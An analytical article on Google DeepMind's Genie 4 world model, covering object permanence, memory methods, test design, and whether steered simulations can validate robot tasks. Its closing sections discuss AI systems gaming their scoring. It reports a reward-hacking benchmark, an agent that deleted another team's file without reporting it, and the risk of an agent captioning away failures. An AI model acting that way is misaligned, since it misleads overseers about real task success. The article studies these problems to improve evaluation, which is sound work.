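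Google DeepMind's Genie 4 page includes a scene of an illustrated city street with brick facades, shop awnings and trees along the pavement. Suppose a user types "a red bicycle leans against the nearest tree", walks round a corner and returns 15 seconds later.

| What the user sees | Appearance | Return | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bicycle appears and is there on return, in the same street | pass | pass | pass |
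| The bicycle appears but is gone on return | pass | fail | pass |
| The bicycle appears, but on return it is blue | pass | fail | pass |
| The bicycle appears and is there on return, but a striped awning is now plain | pass | pass | fail |
| No bicycle appears, and the street stays the same | fail | not applicable | pass |

A consistency score means little without a score for following the text, because a model that ignored every request could get full marks for preservation, as the last row shows. LongLive showed a milder form of this trade-off between preserving the scene and following the text when it kept its stored states across a change of prompt.

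The scene should keep moving even when "nothing else has changed". Taxis should drive on, and some changes have consequences. 虎嗅网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026) gives the example of a stove that catches fire, after which smoke should spread, the sprinklers should start and the people in the kitchen should react, even though the user typed none of this. The return test also depends on what the user asked for. After 15 seconds, a parked bicycle should still be there, but a cyclist riding past should be gone.

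The chance of passing all three tests is lower than the chance of passing any one of them:

$$P(A, R, S) = P(A)\; P(R \mid A)\; P(S \mid A, R)$$

Here $A$, $R$ and $S$ stand for passing the appearance, return and preservation tests. If the three probabilities on the right were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, only about half of all typed changes would pass all three tests. These figures are invented, as Google has not published real ones.

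### Google's own list of limits

Visual details and object permanence (whether things continue to exist when out of view) "can shift or drift over time", according to the first limitation on Google DeepMind's list. This limitation concerns the return and preservation tests. The drift becomes more noticeable in longer sessions, after several complex edits, or when the user moves around the scene.

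Each of these probably results from how such models work. In a long session, small errors have more time to compound. Each edit changes the text condition, which can weaken the description of what the user wanted to keep. Moving around makes the model generate new views while the old ones go out of sight.

Unwanted changes can accumulate over several edits. If a complex edit left the awning unchanged 90% of the time, and the edits were independent, the awning would still be unchanged after five edits only 59% of the time.

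The three conditions are hard to separate in ordinary use. A user has to turn or walk away to run the return test, which also makes drift worse, and every extra edit lengthens the session. To find the main cause, a tester would have to vary one condition at a time, for example by standing still for 45 seconds in one session and walking for 45 seconds in another.

Google DeepMind also warns that Genie 4 can't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy. If a world starts from a photograph of a real street and a shop is missing, the model may have left it out from the start rather than lost it through drift. The only way to tell is to check earlier frames from the same session.

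The two-minute figure for a consistent scene, which Slashdot quotes from TechCrunch, comes without a definition of "consistent", so it can't replace a failure rate. A scene could stay consistent for two minutes while the user walks forward but fail as soon as the user turns round.

Google DeepMind shortened its recordings, so a cut could have removed a failed attempt or the seconds in which an object changed. A recording is therefore good evidence for the return test only if it shows the user turning away and coming back with no cut in between.

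### What viewers noticed in the launch footage

Even in footage that Google had selected and shortened, viewers found apparent faults. Popular AI relays three observations from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers:

- A second castle appears in the dragon race as the camera moves.
- A castle tower changes from square to round between about 0:29 and 0:40.
- A motorcycle rider who starts without a helmet later has one.

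The second castle may not be an error. The opening prompt describes "a huge castle with catapults on its walls" but doesn't limit the world to one castle, whereas the axolotl prompt limits its animals to two. If the second castle is an error, the prompt could have caused it, because a model still following the prompt might draw another castle once the first is out of view.

The tower is a clearer case, because stone towers don't change shape. But the two timestamps are eleven seconds apart in an edited video. If there is a cut between them, the tower may have had much longer to drift, or the two shots may come from different sessions.

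In the opening prompt, the man driving "wears no helmet" and the woman behind him wears an open-face one. Their faces are large and overlap in the picture, so the model may have transferred the helmet from her head to his. It may also have learned from other footage that people on motorcycles usually wear helmets. Without the live prompts, a viewer can't rule out that the user typed "he puts on a helmet" during the ride.

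All three observations bear mainly on preservation. None describes a user adding something, looking away and coming back to check on it.

The viewers' comments also can't be used to work out a failure rate. Google presumably chose clips that looked good, which would hide faults, and the commenters were looking for mistakes and had no reason to list everything that stayed the same. Popular AI rightly calls the comments viewer observations "rather than a controlled audit". They do show that drift can be visible in a launch video, not just in long sessions that push the model to its limits.

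### A winged mouse and a row of porcupines

A user's clip on X is more useful for judging live steering because it shows what the user typed. According to 虎嗅网, the scene is a Victorian tea table with coffee, cakes and a mouse in a suit. The user typed three instructions, which translate as "a porcupine walks past", "the mouse grows wings" and "it flies". The mouse grew wings, took off and landed on a coffee cup, and a row of porcupines walked slowly past behind the cup.

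Both changes to the mouse pass the appearance test. The model also correctly took "it" to mean the mouse, though the word could have meant the porcupine. The prompt didn't ask for the mouse to land on the cup, but once flying it had to land somewhere, so the landing hardly counts as an unwanted change.

The user asked for one porcupine and got a row of them, so the result is a partial failure. 虎嗅网 gives the instructions in Chinese, though, and if the user typed them in English, the original may have been less exact about the number. If the user did ask for only one, the row may have the same cause as the second castle. "A porcupine walks past" has no end point, so if the text stays active after the first animal has passed, another porcupine would also satisfy it.

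虎嗅网 adds that the user could steer the mouse with the WASD keys and switch between first-person and third-person views while the scene stayed coherent. It doesn't say whether the user switched views by typing, and it doesn't describe anyone turning away from the table and back to check whether the mouse still had wings.

The clip dates from the day of the announcement or soon after, three weeks before Google opened the model to subscribers. It shows one successful session, and the number of attempts before it is unknown. Popular AI also points to an early-access video by Tim Simmons of the channel Theoretically Media, which explores scale, consistency and the limits of interaction. Popular AI reports no counts from that video. Detailed tests by subscribers since 18 November are hard to find.

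### Why an object out of view is hard to keep

Once the user has turned the corner, the bicycle exists only in the context, in earlier frames and perhaps in the text condition.

The model can still draw on frames of the bicycle only if the user looks away for less time than the context reaches back. Genie 2 lost places about ten seconds after they went out of view, according to TechTalks, so a 15-second walk would have been too long. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* reports that Genie 3 can use detail from up to a minute earlier.

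Google has not disclosed the length of this window for Genie 4. If it is also about a minute, the frames of the bicycle would be available for nearly the whole period in which a world holds up well. A missing bicycle would then mean that the model had the right frames but failed to use them, so a longer window wouldn't help much.

The text can preserve some things that the frames have lost. If "a red bicycle" is still in the text condition, the model can draw a red bicycle by the tree even after it has lost every frame of the original, though it would probably be a different bicycle. If the original had a wicker basket that the user never mentioned, finding the basket when the user returns suggests that the model used the frames, while a red bicycle without it suggests that the model used only the text.

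Frames also don't show what happens out of view. If the user types "a candle burns on the café table", walks away and comes back half a minute later, the candle should be slightly shorter. If the user types "the waiter blows out the candle" while round the corner, the candle should be out when they return. The latest picture of the table shows a burning candle in both cases, so in the second case the model has to combine that old picture with the newer text.

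### Ways to add memory

A longer context is the obvious remedy, but it takes more time to process. With ordinary attention, doubling the number of stored frames doubles the comparisons for each new frame. Jack Parker-Holder of Google DeepMind told Heise that running Genie 3 in real time while giving it long-term memory, high resolution and a broad range of worlds was "technically very demanding".

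Open systems therefore keep only selected frames. LongLive and Zing-0.5 keep the opening frames, which should help preserve the facades and awnings but predate every typed change. If a user types "a red bicycle leans against the tree" and then "it starts to rain", the opening frames show the tree without the bicycle. Zing-0.5 also keeps a frame from after the latest prompt, but only until the next prompt, so asking for rain could discard the saved frame of the bicycle.

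Other systems look up old frames by place. WorldMem, a research system from 2025 that generates Minecraft worlds, stores past frames with the camera's position and the time. When the camera returns to a place, the system finds stored frames that overlap the current view and gives them to the model, so a frame from several minutes ago can be as useful as one from the last second.

This kind of memory can undo a typed change. Suppose the user walks the length of the street in sunshine, types "snow covers the street" at the far end and walks back. The stored frames of the starting point match the location exactly but show it without snow, so a system that relied too heavily on them would bring back the street without snow. WorldMem's time labels address part of this problem, since they let the model learn that an older view may be out of date. But they don't identify which parts are out of date,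 in this case the bare pavement but not the shape of the buildings.

Looking up frames by place also requires the camera's position. If the user types camera moves as well as pressing keys, the key presses alone aren't enough to calculate that position, so a steerable system would need to estimate it from the picture.

A third method, from Wu and colleagues' *Video World Models with Long-term Spatial Memory* (2025), builds an explicit map. It turns the static parts of generated frames into a cloud of points in 3D space, which it uses to guide later frames. Buildings should stay in place because their points stay fixed. People and traffic move, so they don't fit into it, and a change such as nightfall would make the stored colours wrong throughout the map.

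Memory therefore has to do more in a steered world than in one the user only explores. Without typed changes, the model should usually show a place as it looked before when the user returns. Live steering deliberately makes part of that earlier picture wrong, and the model has to identify which part. Google has not said whether Genie 4 uses any of these methods, or whether Gemini repeats earlier changes in the text so that Genie 4 keeps them.

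### How to measure it

LongLive's published scores cover only two of the three tests. Its text-match score roughly measures appearance, and its subject and background scores roughly measure preservation, but none of its evaluations has a user turn away and return. Google DeepMind's Genie 4 page reports no benchmark results.

It is easiest to measure whether a place looks right on return when the world comes from an existing game. Minecraft, for example, can show exactly what the player should see after turning round, so researchers can compare the generated frame with the real one. A world that Genie 4 invents has no original, so a tester can only compare a place with how it looked earlier in the same session, and must decide which differences the typed change explains.

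In a simple test proposed by Popular AI, the tester puts an object behind a wall, moves away, then comes back and checks the object's position and identity. In a harder version, an agent picks up an object, puts it down, does several other things and then returns to it. The tester should count failures over many runs, including the unattractive ones.

For live steering, the procedure also needs sessions without a typed change. If an awning changes colour after the user adds a bicycle, the edit may have caused it, or the awning may have drifted anyway. The effect of the edit on preservation is the difference between two rates:

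$$\Delta = P(\text{unrequested change} \mid \text{edit}) - P(\text{unrequested change} \mid \text{no edit})$$

Both groups should use the same opening prompt and key presses. Paired sessions may still differ, because models that start from random noise can produce different videos from identical inputs.

Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose the awning changes in 12 of 40 sessions with an edit (30%) and in 8 of 40 without one (20%). The margin of error on that 10-point difference is about 19 points either way, so the edit may have had no effect. Likewise, if a bicycle survives all 20 of 20 returns, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%. At the developer price of 6.05 dollars a minute, 80 one-minute sessions would cost about 484 dollars, which a university group or a magazine could afford.

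### Whether drift shows that there is no world inside

Critics attribute these faults to more than a shortage of memory, because they doubt that a system that generates plausible pictures contains a world at all.

TechTalks' *Why generative world models aren't ready for real-world applications* (2025) says that Genie 3's consistency emerges without an explicit 3D model, and argues that this exposes basic problems with purely generative designs. Nothing in such a system requires the tower to stay square, so it does only when the model happens to predict that it will. In *Google says its new Genie 4 model is a 'key stepping stone'*, *TechRadar* columnist Eric Hal Schwartz objects more broadly that creating convincing fake worlds doesn't mean an AI understands the real one.

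A system with a reliable record of the world would show the tower the same way each time the camera returned to it. Genie 4 sometimes shows it differently. If the observations of this drift are accurate, Genie 4 has no reliable record, and that conclusion is enough for a game designer who needs a locked door to stay locked.

Genie 4 could get details of a scene wrong and still have an internal representation of space, because a representation can be inaccurate. Popular AI notes that the public knows too little about the model's internals to conclude that it has none. Someone who walks past a castle may later misremember the shape of a tower and still know the way back to the gate. Genie 4 could similarly keep a rough layout and lose the details, or it could represent the tower correctly and make the mistake when it draws the frame.

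Research on other networks shows that this is a real possibility. In a 2023 study of Stable Diffusion, which generates single images, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg found that the network's internal numbers encoded how far away each part of the scene was, although it was trained without depth measurements. Changing those numbers changed the layout of the picture, so the network was using them. But depth within one picture is much less information than a record of a street that has been out of view for 15 seconds.

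Researchers could look for such a record in Genie 4 by training a small program, called a probe, to read the unseen bicycle's position from the network's internal numbers. If the probe succeeded, they would change those numbers and check whether the bicycle was somewhere else when it came back into view. This second step is needed because the probe might have found information that the model never uses.

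The probe needs access to the network, and Google offers Genie 4 only through its app and developer services, so for now only Google can run it. Users can run a cruder test by walking round the block and entering the street from the other end. The model then has to draw the far side of the bicycle in the right place, and it can't just copy an earlier frame because none shows that angle. Repeated success would be good evidence that the model has some representation of the street's layout. Failure would be inconclusive, since the model might have the layout but draw it badly.

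## Whether success in a steered simulation can be trusted

When a user asks for a peacock to vanish and it vanishes, the request has succeeded, because the user only wanted the picture to change. A robotics engineer who sees a simulated arm put a game piece on the right square also needs to know whether a real arm making the same movements would have put it there.

### A robot at a checkers board and a pipette over a plate

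Popular AI reports that a simulated Apollo humanoid robot plays checkers in the experiment where Gemini 4 Argon sends its steps to Genie 4 as captions. Leiphone reports that the robot completed its task while new instructions kept arriving. Google DeepMind describes the method on its model page without naming the game or the robot, and says it opens up "an infinite playground for robotics simulations".

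The demonstration shows that Genie 4 can turn written steps into continuous video of a robot handling pieces on a board. Google DeepMind's page gives no success rate or number of attempts. It is also unclear whether the robot played a whole game or only a few moves, and whether anyone checked the moves against the rules.

More basically, it is unclear what moved the arm. Robots of this kind normally run a policy, a program that turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands. Google DeepMind mentions Gemini Robotics, its family of robot-control models, in the heading of the passage, but describes only captions going into Genie 4. If captions were the only input, Genie 4 generated the arm's movements as well as their results, and there were no motor commands to judge as right or wrong.

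The pipetting demonstration, one of Google DeepMind's examples of a complex event, uses a UR5, an industrial arm from Universal Robots. The prompt states that the liquid goes into the lab plate and sets off sparks. Dripping liquid doesn't normally cause sparks, so any sparks in the video come from the text rather than the dispensing. Someone testing a laboratory robot would have to rule out effects that come from the prompt, although a film-maker would want them.

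Popular AI points out that Google's examples include no repeatable physics benchmark comparing generated outcomes with measured ones. One clip of a watermelon bursting believably doesn't show that force and momentum would behave consistently across hundreds of variations.

### How the script can produce the success

Leiphone argues that success in such a simulation may be circular. It compares the danger to the Chinese idiom "calling a deer a horse", from the story of a minister who presented a deer at court as a horse and found courtiers willing to agree. Set out step by step, the objection runs:

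1. The text tells the video model what should happen, for example "the arm dispenses the liquid into well B4".
2. The video model has learned to match its text, so it may draw liquid in the well whether or not the arm's movement would have put it there.
3. Gemini judges from those images whether the step succeeded.
4. Gemini's verdict may therefore reflect the text and reveal little about the movement.

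Leiphone's example compares two pipetting motions, one accurate and one clearly off target. Suppose the arm is meant to fill well B4 of a standard 96-well plate, where the centres of neighbouring wells are 9 millimetres apart. In one run it stops over the centre of B4, and in another it stops 4.5 millimetres to the side, above the ridge between two wells. A real arm would fill the well in the first run and spill at least some of the liquid in the second. If Genie 4 follows the caption both times, both videos end with liquid in B4, and Gemini marks both as successes.

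An agent that learns from these verdicts gets the same reward for either motion, so the reward doesn't train it to correct its aim. If the careless motion is slightly quicker, the agent may even learn to favor it.

Bayes' rule shows how much a successful-looking video reveals about the motion behind it:

$$\frac{P(\text{accurate}\mid D, c)}{P(\text{off target}\mid D, c)} = \frac{P(D\mid \text{accurate},\, c)}{P(D\mid \text{off target},\, c)} \times \frac{P(\text{accurate})}{P(\text{off target})}$$

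Here $D$ means that the video shows a success, and $c$ is the text condition, which is the same for both motions. As an invented example, suppose half of all motions are accurate, and a faithful simulator shows success for 95% of accurate motions and 5% of off-target ones. Then 95% of the videos showing success would come from accurate motions. If the caption raised the rate for off-target motions from 5% to 90%, that share would fall to 51%, barely above the 50% of all motions that are accurate.

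#### How well the premises hold

Google DeepMind's description only partly supports the first premise because it doesn't give the captions' wording. A caption could describe an attempt and leave the result open, as in "the arm lowers the tip and presses the plunger". But Rao has Argon send the video model, Gemini Omni, statements about empty parts of the table, and these don't leave the result open because they also convey that the move worked.

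The second premise may be true, but nobody has publicly measured it in Genie 4. Genie 4 doesn't always follow the text, as the row of porcupines at the tea table suggests. These failures don't make the simulation a better test, though. If the liquid misses the well in the video, Genie 4 may have followed the caption badly, so the failure also reveals little about the arm.

The third premise fits Gemini 3.8 Flash's role in guided events, but Google DeepMind does not say on its page what judged the moves in the checkers experiment. A better judge of pictures wouldn't solve the problem, because if the video shows liquid in B4, "success" is the correct reading of the video.

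Pictures can also fail to show whether an action succeeded. Leiphone notes that a pipette above the right well shows only that the position may be correct, and that an arm that rises again may have transferred nothing. In a real laboratory, an unsure agent could move a camera closer to the well. In Genie 4, the model that generated the first picture also has to invent the close-up, and the caption can again lead it to show a full well.

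### Changing the action and keeping the text

Leiphone proposes testing the second premise directly by starting from the same scene, changing only the action, and checking whether the outcome changes as physics requires. For the pipette, a tester would run the accurate and off-target motions many times each. Repeating the test with one caption that leaves the result open and another that states it would also show how much the text affects the outcome. The counts below are invented.

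| Motion | Caption: "the arm presses the plunger" | Caption: "the liquid lands in well B4" |
|---|---|---|
| Centred over the well | 36 of 40 drawn as successes | 39 of 40 drawn as successes |
| 4.5 mm off target | 6 of 40 drawn as successes | 35 of 40 drawn as successes |

With the open caption, the accurate motion succeeds 75 percentage points more often than the off-target one. With the other caption, the gap shrinks to 10 points, so the outcome depends mostly on the text. In a trustworthy simulator, the gap would stay wide with either caption.

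This test can show that a simulator ignores the action, but not that its physics is right. Genie 4 might respond to aim and still let a drop reach the well from 4 millimetres away when a real drop would miss. The tester also has to know the correct outcome in advance, which is easy for a tip above a ridge and harder for a drop that clings to the pipette.

The test is awkward to run in Genie 4 because keys, mouse movements and typed text can't set a pipette's position to the millimetre. The tester could type "the tip stops 4.5 millimetres to the left of the well", but then the action would be part of the text, and the model might not draw the distance correctly.

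Coarser actions would make a better test. A user could walk a character up to a light switch in some sessions and stop her two metres short in others, then type "she presses the switch and the lamp comes on" each time. If the lamp lights when the character is out of reach of the switch, the text has overridden the action.

### Checking the moves with a separate program

For the checkers task, Leiphone suggests a separate program that checks the positions of the pieces, whether each move is legal, and the result of the game. In the common English and American version, an ordinary piece moves one square diagonally forward, or jumps over an opposing piece and removes it. The program would reject a video in which a piece moved sideways or a captured piece stayed on the board, regardless of the caption.

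However, such a program compares positions before and after a move, so it can't tell how the piece got there. Suppose Apollo's fingers miss the piece, but Genie 4 redraws it behind the hand, on the square named in the caption. The program finds a legal move and passes it. Leiphone warns that a checker can repeat the generating model's mistakes in this way if it relies on a faulty state supplied by that model.

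Pipetting has no rule book of this kind. For physical tasks, Leiphone suggests checking positions, contact and the number of objects, using a separate physics model where necessary. A physics engine calculates movement from shapes, masses and forces, so writing that the lid opens would not make it open.

Rao describes Argon using such an engine with a real robot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot, which had to throw soda cans into a bin with a foot pedal. Argon built a virtual copy of the bin in MuJoCo, a physics engine, and practised there before the robot stepped on the actual pedal. The prompt also asked for two agents, one to check the position of the foot and one to check the hand above the bin.

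A physics engine can still produce wrong results if its description of the world is wrong. If Argon had made the virtual pedal too easy to press, the practice would have gone well, but the real step might have failed. In Spot's case, the mistake would have shown up at the real bin.

### Comparing a video simulator with real robots

Real trials test whether success in the simulator predicts success outside it, but they are slow and expensive, and some situations are too dangerous to stage. A tester can therefore check a simulator against reality only on a sample of tasks, and has to assume that the agreement extends to the rest.

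Google DeepMind has made this comparison with another of its video models, Veo 2. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Veo 2 fine-tuned on robot data. The model takes an image of the scene and a sequence of future robot poses, and generates the views from four cameras as the robot moves through them. The robot policy uses the generated images to choose its next movements, and the cycle repeats.

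The researchers tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot, such as putting grapes into a compartment of a box. They used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and some of the instructions had spelling mistakes or were in another language. Each simulated attempt lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it had succeeded. Across this and the later experiments, they ran more than 1,600 trials on real robots for comparison.

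In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the policies accurately. Its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were too low. An engineer could therefore use the simulator to choose the better of two policies, but not to forecast how often either would succeed.

A harder test used scenes unlike the training data. The researchers used an AI image model to edit the starting image, changing the background, adding a soft toy as a distraction, or introducing a new object for the robot to handle. They then rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would hurt performance least, a new background more, and a new object most.

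To measure mistakes in ranking, Choromanski and colleagues used the mean maximum rank violation:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\;|R_i - R_j|\cdot v_{ij}$$

- $n$ is the number of policies or conditions in the ranking.
- $R_i$ is the real success rate of item $i$.
- $v_{ij}$ is 1 if the simulator put items $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise.

A perfect ranking scores 0, and confusing two items with similar success rates raises the score only slightly. For the strongest policy, the ranking of the different kinds of change scored 0.06, and the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. That correlation is less impressive than it looks because it rests on only a handful of conditions. In a comparison of five policies, the predictions were weakest for new objects, because every policy did badly and there was little difference to detect.

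#### What the Veo results mean for the circularity objection

In the most useful result for this question, Choromanski and colleagues told the robot to put a pink brush in a bowl, and the simulated robot reached for a banana instead. The video followed the policy's movements even though they contradicted the instruction. They found that choosing a more familiar object in this way explained a significant share of the policy's failures with new objects.

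The Veo results suggest that Leiphone goes too far in claiming that an agent can't learn real physical limits at all without outside checks and an independent physics engine. A video model with no separate physics engine can respond to a robot's actions well enough to rank policies, at least when it receives those actions directly. The Veo model also tends to predict too few successes, whereas a simulator that always produced the outcome the robot was attempting would predict too many.

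The simulator also revealed dangerous behaviour. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and shut a pair of scissors inside a laptop when told to close the laptop. The researchers reproduced both scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour.

These results don't carry over directly to checkers in Genie 4, where the known input is a caption rather than a series of robot poses. Choromanski and colleagues also found that contact with small objects remained difficult. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. Both demonstrations depend on contact with small things, either checkers pieces or drops of liquid. The Veo attempts were also much shorter than a Genie 4 session, and the researchers said they had yet to reach their goal of generating consistent video from several cameras for a minute or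 more.

People judged the Veo videos, so the third premise of the objection does not apply to them. The researchers plan to automate the scoring with vision-language models. A model would then judge success from generated pictures, as the objection assumes, although the video would still depend on the robot's actions.

Google may be well placed to run a similar comparison for Genie 4. AI Magazine's *Humanoids Get Smarter* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics 2 can control the whole body of Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik. Researchers could give the real robot and the simulated one the same board and instructions, then count how often the outcomes agree. The comparison would need both good and bad policies, because a simulator that showed every move succeeding would look accurate if the real robot rarely failed.

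### Agents in Genie 3 worlds

Google DeepMind used Genie 3 differently to test its SIMA agent, giving the agent goals to reach by moving through a generated environment. TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* quotes the company as saying that "Genie 3 is not aware of the agent's goal" and simulates the future from the agent's actions. If SIMA had to reach a waterfall and walked the wrong way, there was no caption to make Genie 3 put the waterfall in front of it.

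This arrangement removes the first premise of the circularity objection. Genie 4's robot experiment restores that premise because it sends the steps of the task to the world model. In principle, it would be simple to give the goal only to the agent and to send Genie 4 only the agent's actions and changes to the surroundings, such as "the lights go out".

SIMA 2, the Gemini-based successor that Google DeepMind announced in November 2025, also acted in newly generated Genie 3 worlds. It can learn from its own attempts at tasks set by a Gemini model, which also estimates how well it did. Google DeepMind reported using this method in both Genie worlds and existing games.

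Genie 3 still doesn't receive the goal, but Gemini's interpretation of the generated pictures now affects what the agent learns. If Genie 3 drew a locked door swinging open whenever the agent walked into it, Gemini could count each case as a success, and the agent would learn to walk into doors. Testing the trained agent in an ordinary video game would catch this, because the game's code records whether the door is locked, but it wouldn't show how the agent would handle a real door.

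### Gemini 3.8 Flash and the temptation to cheat

Gemini 3.8 Flash judges its own steps in guided events, so it may be able to appear to succeed without doing the work. The AI safety company Gray Swan has measured how the model behaves in other kinds of task where this is possible.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring through a shortcut without properly doing the job. It measures the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, the highest rate among the 20 models. Google's newer Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%.

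The scenarios covered 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Faisal notes that the margins of error are wide but unlikely to explain the large gap between Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Gemini 4 models.

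Gray Swan did not test Gemini 3.8 Flash's work in Genie 4, so the 62.8% figure doesn't estimate how often Flash wrongly marks a step in a generated world as complete. Google has not said whether Flash receives a score for completing steps there, and without one it may be less likely to cheat. The result also doesn't apply to the checkers experiment, which used Argon.

There is good reason not to make Flash the only judge of its own plan, since its captions can make the plan appear to succeed. If a juggler's torches kept burning after he dipped them in a bucket of water, Flash could send the caption "the torches are out", and Genie 4 would probably draw them that way. This would be a sensible repair in a street performance, but in a robot test the same kind of caption would erase the failure the tester was looking for. A tester should keep a record of every caption and throw out any run in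 which the agent announced the result before the robot had acted.
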